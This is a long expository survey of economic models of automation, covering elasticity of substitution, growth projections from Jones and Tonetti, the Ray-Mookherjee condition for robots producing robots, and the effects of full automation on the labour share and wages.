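*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) sets σ to 1 in its main model. Capital and labour then combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, so output has no ceiling, and capital's share of income equals β, the fraction of tasks that machines perform. With β at 0.99, workers would receive one per cent of income. With the same β, but σ = 1/2 and 10,000 machines per worker, they would receive about half, because the output of the few tasks that still need them would be so scarce.

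### From partial to full automation

Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, examines what changes when the last task is automated. In his model, a complex task has two complementary sub-tasks. Within a sub-task, people and programmable machines substitute for each other with an elasticity above 1. Under partial automation, only people can perform one of the sub-tasks. More machines then raise wages and push the labour share towards one. The shortage of human work eventually stops growth, unless the population grows or workers become more productive. Under full automation, machines can perform both sub-tasks. The labour share then tends to zero, and growth can continue without an increase in human work.

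People and machines thus turn from complements into substitutes, although neither the elasticity across sub-tasks nor the elasticity within them has changed. A simple version of the model has σ = 1/2 across sub-tasks and perfect substitution within them. Under partial automation, output is 4KL/(K+L), twice the running example for σ = 1/2, and the labour share is K/(K+L). Under full automation, output is K + L and the labour share is L/(K+L):

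| Machines per worker | Labour share, one sub-task automated | Labour share, both automated |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 20% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

The more machines an economy has built up before the last task is automated, the more income then moves from workers to the owners of machines. Decades of a rising labour share don't protect against this, because the build-up of machines that raises the share under partial automation also causes its later collapse.

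Growiec's main example is photography. Kodak employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak. A team of fifteen founded Instagram in 2010 and sold it to Facebook two years later for over a billion dollars. He also contrasts the bookseller Borders, which automated its inventory and invoicing, with Amazon, which he says automated the whole service. Neither example fits the model very well. Kodak's workers made film and cameras, and Instagram leaves the equivalent work to phone manufacturers. Amazon still needs people in its warehouses and delivery vans, so it is only partly automated by the model's definition.

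Growiec's objection to Acemoglu and Restrepo is stronger. In their account, automation displaces workers from some tasks but also makes the economy more productive, which raises demand for labour in the others. New tasks create further work for people. Growiec points out that this account assumes that some tasks always remain beyond machines and that machines cannot perform new tasks at first. If machines can perform a new task from the start, it need not create any jobs.

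Jones and Tonetti see a different problem with new tasks. When σ is below 1, each added task can also hold up production, so new tasks may well reduce output. They therefore keep the list of tasks fixed and treat inventions as new ways to perform old ones. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox, and now with a GPS-guided tractor.

### Jones and Tonetti's projections

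Jones and Tonetti wanted to find out how much past growth came from automation and what this implies for AI. They used official American statistics on output, capital, labour and income shares for private business from 1950 to 2023, and for several industries. No statistical agency measures β, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least a hundred essential tasks for each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. For private business as a whole, β rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023.

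In the model, switching from a worker to a machine brings no immediate gain in productivity, because a firm switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. The data imply that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did at theirs. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87 per cent of later growth in total factor productivity (the growth that more capital and labour do not explain) would not have happened.

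To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to their model. Research uses the same automated tasks as the rest of the economy, so better machines lead to more research, which leads to better machines and more automation. In their January 2026 draft, with σ at 0.5, this loop made output per person only 4 per cent higher by 2040, and 19 per cent higher by 2060, than it would have been at a constant growth rate. In their March draft, they lowered σ to 0.3, and the gain by 2060 fell to 13 per cent.

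The March draft also has a scenario in which all machines improve as fast, relative to workers, as those in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is a sign that the model no longer describes anything real. The scenario starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 per cent, already about twice the historical average, so it is best read as an upper extreme. Jones and Tonetti's NBER working paper followed on 23 November 2026.

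Jones and Tonetti also vary what happens to the last tasks:

| The last tasks | Capital's share in the long run | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 3% always need people | falls to zero | falls to about 0.5% a year |
| The human fraction shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | stays near its present level | can be very high |
| Machines take over every task at some date | reaches 100% | explodes |

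When machines improve at the rate typical of private business, the growth paths in all three cases are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from several decades of growth figures which of the three economies they lived in. This fits the table of outputs above, where automating the last tasks made no difference until machines were very abundant.

In the middle case, which matters most for whether labour is essential, every unit of output still needs some human work, but the amount keeps shrinking. The capital share settles at a constant, so capital and labour combine as in a Cobb-Douglas function, even though σ across tasks is only 0.3. The elasticity between capital and labour is higher than the elasticity across tasks because firms automate more when wages rise.

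Long-run growth in this case is Φn/(1-Φ), where n is population growth and Φ measures the strength of the feedback between research and automation. With Φ at 0.95 and n at 1 per cent, growth eventually reaches 19 per cent a year, though only after a very long time. If Φ exceeds 1, growth explodes. Φ would exceed 1 if the long-run capital share were 38 per cent instead of 36, with the other parameters unchanged. Growth can therefore explode even when labour is essential.

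### How fast automation goes

The loudest objection to these projections is that automation will go much faster. The model turns this into a question about one number. When income shares are steady, output per person grows at the rate at which workers themselves improve, plus

x/(1-σ)

where x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that firms automate each year. For American private business x has averaged 1.7 per cent, which adds 2.4 points to growth when σ is 0.3.

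Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that by July the fastest scenario's growth rate for 2040 had reached 13 per cent, and predicts at least 30 per cent by that year. If σ is 0.3 and workers improve by half a per cent a year, 30 per cent growth requires an x of about 21 per cent, which means firms automate half of the remaining human tasks every three years or so. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are very optimistic about what AI will be able to do but still consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Their baseline of 4 to 5 per cent growth requires an x of only about 3 per cent.

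Automation can also be uneven within a single kind of work. Suppose a research project consists of monitoring experiments and writing software, and two teams do these jobs at the same time, taking 100 days each. If AI agents take over 80 per cent of the monitoring and 25 per cent of the programming, they do more than half of the work, but the project still takes 75 days. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the similar example that computers invert matrices almost instantly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He expects the large gains to come only after automation has removed the vast majority of these weak links.

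In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously economists take these weak links. This is partly right, but two people who agree on σ can still differ tenfold in their forecasts because they disagree about x.

The historical value of x is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT to measure automation "heroic", and their own checks suggest that the result depends heavily on it. If firms automated tasks at half the rate that ChatGPT reported, the minimum advantage of machines over workers in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. A historian of technology's disagreement with ChatGPT about a few dozen tasks could change the result more than most disputes in economic theory would.

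### What the choice of σ changes

Since β is hard to observe, Jones and Tonetti also express the ceiling in terms of spending. Suppose that machines become infinitely good at tasks that now account for a share s of costs, while everything else stays the same. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1-s))^(σ/(1-σ))

Software makes up about 2 per cent of American output, so unlimited free software would raise output by only 2 per cent if σ is 1/2. Cognitive work that a person could do remotely might account for a third of output. Making it free and unlimited would raise output by half if σ is 1/2, and by much less if σ is lower.

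Low elasticities make losses worse as well. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, quotes a calculation from Jones and Tonetti in which a tenfold improvement in tasks worth one per cent of output adds less than one per cent, whereas a tenfold deterioration in the same tasks cuts output by 68 per cent on impact. The CES formula gives that 68 per cent when σ is 0.2. All four results below depend heavily on σ:

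| σ across tasks | Ceiling per worker, β = 0.9 | Ceiling per worker, β = 0.99 | Gain from unlimited cognitive work | Loss if 1% of tasks get ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18 | 316 | 11% | 68% |
| 0.3 | 27 | 720 | 19% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 10,000 | 50% | 8% |
| 0.75 | 10,000 | 100 million | 238% | 3% |

Jones and Tonetti give two reasons for a low σ. First, most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are below 1, and σ across tasks should be lower still, since those estimates include the effect of firms automating more tasks. Second, when the elasticity is below 1, an input's share of income should fall as the input becomes abundant. Computing power has grown enormously, yet the share of income that private business pays for information technology fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent.

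The fall in the computer share is good evidence that more computing power did not easily replace other inputs over those 25 years. It is weaker evidence about a period in which computers take over tasks they could not do before, because automating new tasks raises β, which can increase the computer share at any σ.

A fixed σ also leaves out a common response to a bottleneck, redesigning production so that the task disappears. Electric lighting, for example, made lamplighters unnecessary without a machine that could climb lamp posts and light the gas. In the model, this counts as automating the task, but someone listing jobs that machines cannot do might have put lamplighting near the top. The 68 per cent loss has the opposite problem, because it is the immediate loss, before anyone has moved workers or machines to the tasks that failed.

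### Automation that is possible but does not pay

Task models usually assume that firms use a machine wherever one can do the job. Bastani and colleagues, for example, assume that capital is cheaper than labour in every task it can perform, and in their scenarios automating a task initially cuts its cost by 20 per cent. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, drop this assumption and let firms choose how accurate an AI system to buy.

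The argument starts from scaling laws, the regular relationships between an AI model's performance and the data, computing power and model size that go into it. Each increase in these inputs brings a smaller improvement than the one before, so each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last. A more accurate system saves labour because it leaves less for people to check and decide. The firm stops paying for accuracy when the next improvement costs more than the labour it saves.

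Suppose that a firm spends $100,000 a year on a task and can choose between three systems:

| Share of the work the system does | Cost of the system | Remaining wages | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $1,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 |
| 90% | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 95% | $100,000 | $5,000 | $105,000 |

The firm buys the system that does 90 per cent of the work. It could automate more, but would lose money by doing so.

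Li and colleagues applied the idea to computer vision, using 420 tasks from 263 occupations and a survey of 3,778 experts on how accurate a system has to be. They found that an individual firm would benefit from automating work that accounts for about 11 per cent of the pay for these tasks, with most of the saving coming from partial automation. The share rises sharply if one provider can sell the same system to every firm that performs the task, because the firms then split the development cost.

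In *AI, scale and task-based theories of automation*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues build such fixed costs into a model of the whole economy. They project that 23 per cent of American firms, accounting for 60 per cent of employment, will use computer vision to automate work by 2035. In their model the elasticity between labour and AI falls from above 1 to below 1 as automation spreads, the reverse of Growiec's switch, so the labour share first falls and then recovers. The two results are compatible because Growiec's switch happens when machines become able to perform the last sub-task, whereas Lashkari and colleagues study firms' adoption of a technology that can perform only some tasks.

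Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their calculation supports this at today's wages and computing costs. In the task model, however, wages rise relative to the price of machines as the remaining human work becomes scarcer. If wages in the example rose twentyfold and the cost of the systems stayed the same, the firm would spend $210,000 with the 90 per cent system and $200,000 with the 95 per cent one. People can therefore keep doing the last few per cent of a task for a long time because replacing them is too expensive, but the firm gains more from replacing them as their work becomes more valuable.

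## Machines that produce machines: the self-replication condition

In the task model, rising wages eventually make it worthwhile to replace people, because the price of machines does not rise with wages. But their price may rise too if people have to build them. Suppose a robot replaces one worker for a year and takes one worker a year to build. When the wage doubles, the labour cost of the robot doubles too, so the robot never becomes cheaper than the worker.

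Ray and Mookherjee worked out how efficient robots must be at making robots before the price of robots stops following the wage. For a CES function, this condition is an inequality in σ, α and the robot efficiency ν.

### Robots as a product

The model economy has infinitely many consumption goods and three sectors that supply the others: machines, robot services and education. Producing robot services, like producing consumption goods, requires both machines and tasks, which either people or robots can perform. Returns to scale are constant. In this section, σ is the elasticity of substitution between machines and tasks within a sector.

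Like electricity, robot services cannot be stored, and firms use them as they are produced. A durable robot counts as a machine in the robot sector, which uses it, along with tasks such as maintenance, to produce these services.

Savers can accumulate machines without limit. Human labour is the only input that nobody can produce, although people can pay for education and change occupation. The main version of the model has no technical progress, so every change in it comes from growth in the number of machines per person.

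Ray and Mookherjee assume that robots can perform every task without people. One unit of robot services performs ν units of a task, where ν may be tiny. They give the example of a burger chain, which they think still employs cooks because automating the kitchen doesn't pay at current wages, not because it is impossible.

If a unit of robot services costs p and a worker earns w, firms prefer robots only when p/ν is below w, so a positive ν is not enough to make automation profitable. With ν at 0.01, it takes a hundred robots to replace one cook. If p rises along with the wage, p/ν may stay above w forever.

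### Deriving the condition

Let the rental price of a machine be 1, so that p is the price of a robot in machine rents. If robots perform all the tasks in the robot factory, each unit of a task costs p/ν. Under competition, the price of a robot equals its unit cost:

p = c(1, p/ν)

The robot price p appears on both sides of the equation because robots are an input to their own production. If a finite p solves the equation, machines and robots can produce more robots at finite cost without any people.

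Putting p/ν in place of the wage in the CES cost function gives

p^(1-σ) = α^σ + (1-α)^σ (p/ν)^(1-σ)

and collecting the terms in p gives

p^(1-σ) × [1 - (1-α)^σ ν^(σ-1)] = α^σ

The right-hand side is positive, so the square bracket must be positive too. For σ below 1, this requires

ν > (1-α)^(σ/(1-σ))

A CES function satisfies the self-replication condition for every positive ν when σ is 1 or higher. With α = 1/2, the robot price p is 4/ν at σ = 1 and 4 - ν at σ = 2. In the second case, the price falls to zero at ν = 4 because robots could then multiply without machines. Ray and Mookherjee exclude this case by assuming that every sector needs machines.

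For α = 1/2, the thresholds are:

| σ | Robot efficiency must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.002 |
| 1 or more | 0 |

As the section on the axes showed, when σ is below 1 a unit of labour can make at most (1-α)^(-σ/(1-σ)) units of output, however many machines it works with. A robot does the work of ν units of labour, so it can make at most ν(1-α)^(-σ/(1-σ)) robots. The threshold condition requires this number to exceed one or, as Trammell and Korinek put it, that one robot with enough machines be able to produce more than one robot. They report that this was called the "von Neumann singularity condition" in the 2017 version of the model, after John von Neumann's work on self-replicating automata.

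The general condition does not need a CES function. When the price of a robot is set to 1 and the rental price of machines falls to zero, the remaining unit cost of a robot, which is the cost of the tasks, must be below 1.

This version also covers a robot factory with several tasks. Suppose making a robot takes 0.4 units of assembly and 0.2 units of design, in fixed proportions. If robots have an efficiency of 1 in assembly but only 0.25 in design, making a robot uses up 0.4/1 + 0.2/0.25 = 1.2 robots, and the condition fails. If their design efficiency rises to 0.5, it uses up 0.8 robots and the condition holds. A single task that robots do badly can therefore stop them from replicating, even if it is a small part of the work.

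Ray and Mookherjee treat all machines as interchangeable, and likewise all robots, but they explain what changes if there are many kinds. For growth, the condition must hold for at least one kind of machine in an essential sector and for every robot that its production needs, directly or indirectly. For the labour share to vanish, it must hold for every kind of robot. As evidence that machines producing machines is not just hypothetical, they cite AutoML, a 2017 Google project in which a machine-learning algorithm learned to build others. But designing algorithms is only part of the production process, which also includes making the chips.

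### A worked example

In Ray and Mookherjee's main example, σ is 1/2 and α is 1/2 in the robot sector. If a unit of a task costs q, the unit cost of a robot is ½(1 + √q)², and with q = p/ν the solution is

p = 1/(√2 - 1/√ν)²

The robot price is about 5.8 machine rents at ν = 1 and about 66 at ν = 0.6, and there is no solution at ν = 0.5.

A graph of the cost of making a robot with robot labour against the robot price p shows why. Cost equals price along the 45-degree line. The cost curve starts above this line, because a robot factory would have to pay for its machines even if robots were free. The curve then flattens as p rises, with its slope approaching 1/(2ν). If ν is above 1/2, this limit is less than 1, so the curve eventually crosses the line, and the crossing gives the robot price. At ν = 1/2 the cost is p + √(2p) + ½, which exceeds p at every price, so the curve never reaches the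 line.

We can also check the solution by counting machines and robots. At ν = 1, about 5.83 machines and 2.41 robots produce 3.41 robots. Replacing the 2.41 robots used in production leaves one for the rest of the economy, at a cost of 5.83 machine rents. So 71 per cent of robot services are used to produce robot services.

In the rest of the example economy, consumption goods and machines both have the production function √(KL), where L now stands for tasks, and robots and people are perfect substitutes in every task. While people do all the work, the wage in machine rents equals the number of machines per worker. Robots become worthwhile once the wage exceeds p/ν:

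| ν | Robot price | Robots that go back into robot-making | Machines per worker when robots start to pay | Lowest return on a machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | – | never | 0% |
| 0.51 | 5,151 | 99% | 10,100 | 0.5% |
| 0.6 | 66 | 91% | 110 | 4.8% |
| 0.75 | 14.8 | 82% | 20 | 11% |
| 1 | 5.8 | 71% | 5.8 | 21% |

The last column is the rent on a machine divided by the highest price a machine can reach, before depreciation. This ratio affects whether people keep saving.

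If ν is 1/2 or less, robots always cost more than the people they would replace. The robot sector shuts down, growth in income per person eventually stops, and labour receives half of income at every date. If ν is above 1/2 and the economy keeps growing, the labour share tends to zero. The change at ν = 1/2 is less abrupt than this contrast suggests, because at ν = 0.51 robots satisfy the condition but nobody would use them until there were ten thousand machines per worker.

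When the condition holds, p/ν also limits what firms pay for a task while people are still doing it, since firms could switch to robots. Ray and Mookherjee prove the general result (their Proposition 1) that self-replication puts a ceiling on the robot price, measured in machine rents, in every equilibrium. The ceiling depends only on the robot sector's technology, not on consumer demand or the number of workers.

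### What the main theorem requires

Theorem 1 describes where such an economy ends up. Besides competition and constant returns, it has the following premises:

- Robots alone can perform every task in every sector.
- The robot sector satisfies the self-replication condition.
- Some households are patient enough to keep saving at the lowest return that machines can earn.
- Human skill cannot be scaled up like machines. A saver can own a thousand machines of the same kind, but a worker has only one body and can at most retrain for a better occupation.
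- Demand is asymptotically homothetic, which means that as people become very rich, the fractions of their spending that go to different goods settle down and depend only on prices.

The first four premises imply that income per person grows without limit, and that robots' share of the cost of tasks approaches 100 per cent in every sector that keeps growing. Adding the fifth implies that labour's share of national income tends to zero. Wages need not fall, and Ray and Mookherjee give conditions under which they rise without limit.

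Growth continues because self-replication limits the price of machines. Robots can make machines, so a machine never costs more than a fixed multiple of the rent it earns, and the return on buying one never falls below a certain level. A household that wants to save at that return keeps saving indefinitely.

The example shows how demanding the patience premise can be. Suppose that machines lose 5 per cent of their value each period and savers require a net return of 3 per cent, so that machines must earn 8 per cent. At ν = 0.75 the return never falls below 11 per cent, and growth never stops. At ν = 0.6 the return falls to 8 per cent when there are 39 machines per worker, and people stop adding machines. Robots would become profitable only at 110 machines per worker, so the economy never uses its self-replicating technology, and labour keeps half of income for ever.

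### Why complementarity does not protect the labour share

When σ is below 1, accumulating machines normally pushes the labour share towards one, because labour stays scarce. Theorem 1 still holds for any σ below 1 if ν is high enough.

If robots can replicate, tasks do not stay scarce. At ν = 1, a task costs at most 5.83 times the rent on a machine, and at that price a sector with σ = 1/2 uses 2.41 machines per unit of tasks. From then on, owners who add machines also add robots in proportion. Tasks still account for 71 per cent of the sector's costs, as expected with complementary inputs, but robots do nearly all of them. The money paid for robots covers the machines and robots used to make them, and after enough rounds all of it reaches the owners of machines.

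Within each sector, machines cannot fully replace tasks, so the isoquant for machines and tasks never touches the axis where tasks are zero. But the isoquant for the whole economy, drawn for machines and people, does touch the axis where labour is zero. In the example with ν = 1, 4.83 machines, including those that make the robots, produce one unit of the consumption good without human labour. The slope at that axis is 5.83, which is therefore the choke wage. Labour is not essential in this economy, even though σ is 1/2 in every robot factory.

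Ray and Mookherjee suggest that their theory may help explain the recent fall in the labour share. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014) attributed much of the fall to cheaper capital goods. In an ordinary two-input model, that explanation requires σ above 1, but studies of individual industries mostly find σ below 1. The theory removes this contradiction because it does not require σ above 1. However, it does not show that robots were already close to replicating themselves while the labour share was falling, and the AutoML project is weak evidence that they were.

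### How labour could keep a share

Ray and Mookherjee drop the premises one at a time to see which ones the result needs. Without self-replication, the labour share stays above some positive level for ever. This result, their Proposition 3, also assumes that tasks keep a minimum share of costs in every sector, as they do for a CES function with σ of 1 or less, and that people can do the work in the robot factory by themselves. People are then still needed to make robots, so when labour becomes scarce, robots become expensive too.

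Trammell and Korinek's simplified version shows that robots can still be useful in this case. Suppose that a robot fully replaces a worker in making consumption goods but does only 0.4 of a worker's job in the robot factory. With σ = 1/2 and plenty of machines, a person can make up to two robots, while a robot can make at most 0.8. Output rises if people move into robot-making, where four workers can supply almost eight robots. The limit on output doubles, but growth still ends, and labour's share of income tends to one. Trammell and Korinek think it natural to assume that robot-making is harder to automate than most other work.

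The same point applies to a popular argument about AI. *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* explains why so many models of full automation imply a vanishing labour share. If machines can do everything people can and outnumber them, the machines' owners will earn more than workers do, just as the world's non-Italians together earn more than its Italians. The argument depends on the assumption that machines can vastly outnumber people, but if people have to build the machines, the number of people limits the number of machines.

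Some goods, such as Ray and Mookherjee's examples of live music and hand-made pottery, may need people by their nature. Under their Proposition 5, such goods do not stop growth as long as robots can still make robots, machines and education. The labour share then cannot exceed the fraction of spending that goes to these goods. Their relative price keeps rising, and if demand is elastic enough, people spend a shrinking fraction of their income on them, so the labour share again tends to zero.

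That last step depends on another elasticity of substitution, the one between goods. Suppose that concerts account for 5 per cent of spending and their relative price rises a hundredfold. Their share falls to 0.5 per cent if the elasticity between concerts and other goods is 1.5, but rises to 34 per cent if it is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity across tasks of 0.3 to 0.5. With an elasticity in that range, the protected goods' share of spending would also rise. Proposition 5 therefore gives no reason to expect the labour share to vanish when some goods require people and have no close substitutes.

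Demand can also shift towards human work as people get richer, even if robots can eventually make everything. Workers can keep moving into whatever goods firms may not yet have automated. This does not work in the long run if demand is homothetic, meaning that the share of spending on each good does not change with income. Suppose that half of spending goes to the first good on a list, a quarter to the second, and so on, and that firms automate one good per decade in that order. After a century, the remaining goods account for about a thousandth of spending.

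Ray and Mookherjee construct a case in which automation never stops but labour's share of income rises slightly. People spread their spending equally over n goods, n increases with income, and firms have automated only the first √n of them. The share of spending that goes to automated goods falls from 10 per cent when there are 100 goods to 1 per cent when there are 10,000. Labour's share of income therefore rises towards its share in the goods that people still make.

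They consider this unlikely, since demand would have to keep shifting towards the goods that are becoming more expensive. Their result holds as long as tastes do not systematically favour human work. But they cite Hubmer (2018) and Jaimovich and co-authors (2019), who found that people with higher incomes spend more on labour-intensive goods. This evidence somewhat weakens the premise, although nobody knows whether the pattern would hold at incomes a hundred times higher.

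People might instead become more skilled without changing occupation. If each doubling of their productivity took the same amount of education, human capital could keep pace with machines and labour would keep its share. Proposition 4 rules this out when each further improvement requires more education than the last, with no upper limit. Robots cap the price of many tasks, which limits the reward for that extra education. Where the price of a task does keep rising, robots do almost all of the work.

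Finally, inventors might favour people, for example by creating new tasks that only people can do at first. Ray and Mookherjee share Growiec's doubt that new tasks must work this way. In their Theorem 2, inventors can improve machines, robots or people at the same cost, and they earn a licence fee proportional to total spending on whichever they improve. As machines accumulate, spending on them grows without limit, so inventors eventually improve machines as fast as possible. Human productivity can at best grow as fast as that of machines, and the labour share tends to zero.

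The theorem assumes that machines keep accumulating and that science offers equal opportunities in all three directions. Ray and Mookherjee admit that a built-in bias towards improving people's productivity could preserve the labour share, but they see no reason why that or any of the other exceptions should be inevitable. However, the main theorem predicts a vanishing labour share only if all its premises hold, and those about robot-making and demand are the most doubtful in the real world.

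Everything in the model except human labour can be produced, so it omits land and minerals, which could eventually limit growth and earn most of the income.

### When people are the scarce input to AI

The same algebra can lead to a very different distribution of income. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an AI sector that employs two kinds of workers. Substitutable workers, such as routine coders and data analysts, help to build AI but also compete with it elsewhere in the economy. Complementary workers, such as machine-learning engineers, are indispensable to building it. The main model uses Cobb-Douglas functions, and an extension gives the AI sector a CES function with the unit cost

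c = (1/A) × [α_S^σ w_S^(1-σ) + α_C^σ w_C^(1-σ)]^(1/(1-σ))

Here A is the productivity of the AI sector, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of workers in building AI. The subscripts S and C mark the share parameters and wages of substitutable and complementary workers.

While firms outside the AI sector use both AI and substitutable workers for the same work, the two must cost the same. The price of AI is therefore w_S, which is also the price of an input to AI. Setting c equal to w_S and solving gives

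w_C/w_S = [(A^(1-σ) - α_S^σ)/α_C^σ]^(1/(1-σ))

For σ below 1, this makes sense only if A exceeds α_S^(σ/(1-σ)). This condition is the self-replication threshold with A in place of ν and α_S in place of 1-α. The two match because in both models the price of the product is tied to the price of one of its inputs. In Ray and Mookherjee's model, the same formula gives the rent on a machine relative to the price of a task that robots perform.

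However, the input that remains scarce in Ray and Mookherjee is machines, which savers can accumulate, while in Jackson and Kanik it is engineers, whose number is fixed. With σ = 1/2 and equal weights, the ratio of engineers' wages to those of substitutable workers is (√(2A) - 1)², which is 1 when A is 2, 9 when A is 8 and 81 when A is 50. Because Jackson and Kanik's model has no capital, all income under competition goes to labour at every level of A, but the engineers' share grows as A rises.

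Jackson and Kanik also let AI replace substitutable workers in building AI. At first this changes neither wages nor output. Once AI has replaced all the substitutable workers outside the AI sector, the wage ratio keeps rising without limit, whereas it would level off if AI could not help to build AI. AI that contributes to its own production therefore doesn't make labour dispensable as long as some work still requires people.

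Market power raises the threshold. In Jackson and Kanik's main model, a monopolist that charges 50 per cent more than its unit cost has the same effect on the wage ratio as dividing A by 1.5. By a similar calculation, if robot makers in Ray and Mookherjee's model buy robots from one another at a 50 per cent markup, the threshold for σ = 1/2 rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A robot maker that used its own robots would avoid the markup.

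Which model fits better depends on whether AI can do the engineers' work, and Jackson and Kanik assume that it can't. They add that computing infrastructure, energy, land or data could also be the scarce input. The owners of those resources would then receive the gains that go to engineers in the model.

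## Wages when machines can replace all labour

Labour's share of income can tend to zero while the wage rises, levels off or falls. The wage's path depends on the slope of the isoquant where it meets the axis, on whether land or another input stays scarce, and on which machines improve.

### How the slope at the axis limits wages

Solow observed that w/r tends to a finite limit when isoquants reach the axes at an intermediate slope. If machines can produce alone, the wage itself also tends to a finite limit in this case. As machines accumulate, r falls towards its lower limit, the output of a machine without labour, so the wage approaches that output multiplied by the slope at the axis. If the slope is infinite, the wage rises without limit.

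Three functions used earlier show the difference:

| Machines per worker | Wage, σ = 2 | Wage, Y = K/4 + KL/(K+L) | Wage, Y = ½K + ½L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.75 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 25.25 | 1.00 | 0.5 |

The second function has a choke wage of four machine rents, and a machine's rent falls towards 1/4, so the wage stops at 1.

Under a CES function with σ above 1 but finite, the wage eventually grows in proportion to (K/L)^(1/σ). If σ is 2, a hundred times as many machines per worker raise the wage tenfold. If σ is 10, doubling the wage takes about a thousand times as many. The wage still has no upper limit, but for a long time workers would hardly notice the difference from perfect substitution.

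In Proposition 2, Ray and Mookherjee extend the result to an economy with many goods and occupations. For each occupation, they define θ as the marginal product of robots divided by that of people, in the limit where human work becomes negligible relative to robot services. θ is the reciprocal of the slope at the axis, with robots in place of machines. Every wage stays bounded if θ has a positive lower bound across all occupations outside education, and every wage grows without limit if it does not.

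The proposition needs all the premises of the theorem on the vanishing labour share, and three more. Very rich people must still spend a positive fraction of their income on every good, whatever the prices. The marginal product of every input in a sector, including each task, must rise without limit as its quantity falls to zero. The cost of retraining from one occupation to another must have an upper limit.

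In the earlier example with perfect substitution and a robot efficiency ν of 1, θ is 1 and a robot costs 5.8 machine rents. The wage cannot exceed that price, which buys about 1.2 units of the consumption good. If robots become four times as efficient, the most the wage can buy falls to 0.27 units. In Ray and Mookherjee's other example, where robots and people accomplish more by working together, θ is zero and the wage has no upper limit. With the numbers used earlier, when there are a million robots per person, one more person is worth about 501 robots.

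Wages can also grow without limit even if each occupation's wage has a ceiling. Suppose that a person in the first occupation on an endless list is ultimately worth one robot, in the second two robots, and so on. There is then always a better-paid occupation further down the list. Because retraining costs are limited, low-paid workers can afford to move there, so all wages rise. Education is exempt from the condition because it cannot raise all wages on its own. If only teachers' wages kept rising, everyone would eventually become a teacher, and they would supply more education than anyone could use.

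Ray and Mookherjee measure wages in machine rents. Without technical progress, the prices of consumer goods in this unit have upper and lower limits, so a wage that is bounded in machine rents is also bounded in goods. In the version of their model with technical progress, where inventors can improve machines, robots or people, wages have a ceiling in machine rents, but the prices of goods in the same unit keep falling. Workers can therefore buy more and more goods, even though robots are perfect substitutes for them.

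### Perfect substitutes and high wages

Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the forum post that introduced his version of the σ = 2 function, asks what can be concluded from such models in general. By full automation he means that AI and robots can make everything people consume, using inputs that cost less than people now earn for the same work. He assumes that effective capital becomes very plentiful and that technology augmenting labour stands still. The effect on wages then depends on how easily capital replaces labour, and on returns to scale in the two together:

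| Returns to scale in capital and labour | Gross but imperfect substitutes | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | could rise or fall | fall |
| Constant | rise | could rise or fall |
| Increasing | rise | rise |

The surprising entry is the one for constant returns and perfect substitutes. The wage is then a fixed number that more machines don't change, but nothing in the theory makes this number low. Trammell's example is an economy that uses capital both as robots and as the equipment that people and robots work with. A simple version is

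Y = √(E(L+R))

where E is equipment, R is the number of robots, and a robot takes as much capital as m pieces of equipment, so K = E + mR. Below m machines per worker, firms build no robots and the wage is ½√(K/L). Above that level they divide capital between the two uses so that its marginal product is the same in both, and output becomes

Y = (K + mL)/(2√m)

This is a straight-line isoquant with a wage of √m/2, which is high if robots take a lot of capital to make.

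Suppose robots become available when there are 100 machines per worker and the wage is 5. If a robot takes as much capital as 25 machines, the wage drops to 2.5 and stays there. If it takes as much as 400, firms build no robots at first, and the wage rises to 10 before it levels off. Trammell compares robots to extra population. Under constant returns, a larger population with proportionally more equipment earns the same wage as before. Wages fall only if a robot takes less capital than each worker already had.

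Trammell argues that even if a robot could do a person's job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, the person could still earn a decent wage under constant returns, because the kilowatt-hour would itself become very valuable. Cheap robots in a single occupation do threaten its wages, because they lower the price of what it produces. Cheap robots would threaten wages across the whole economy only if returns were decreasing.

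It can also be correct for most workers while others gain. Consider an economy with one specialist and nine routine workers, in which machines are perfect substitutes for the routine workers only:

Y = (½√(K + routine workers) + ½√specialists)²

Without machines, the specialist earns 1 and each routine worker earns 0.33. With 891 machines, the specialist earns 7.75 and each routine worker earns 0.26. The average wage rises from 0.40 to 1.01, although nine out of ten people earn less.

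### Land and the case for wages below subsistence

If land is in fixed supply, doubling machines and labour less than doubles output. Take machines and workers as perfect substitutes and write T for land:

Y = T^γ (K+L)^(1-γ)

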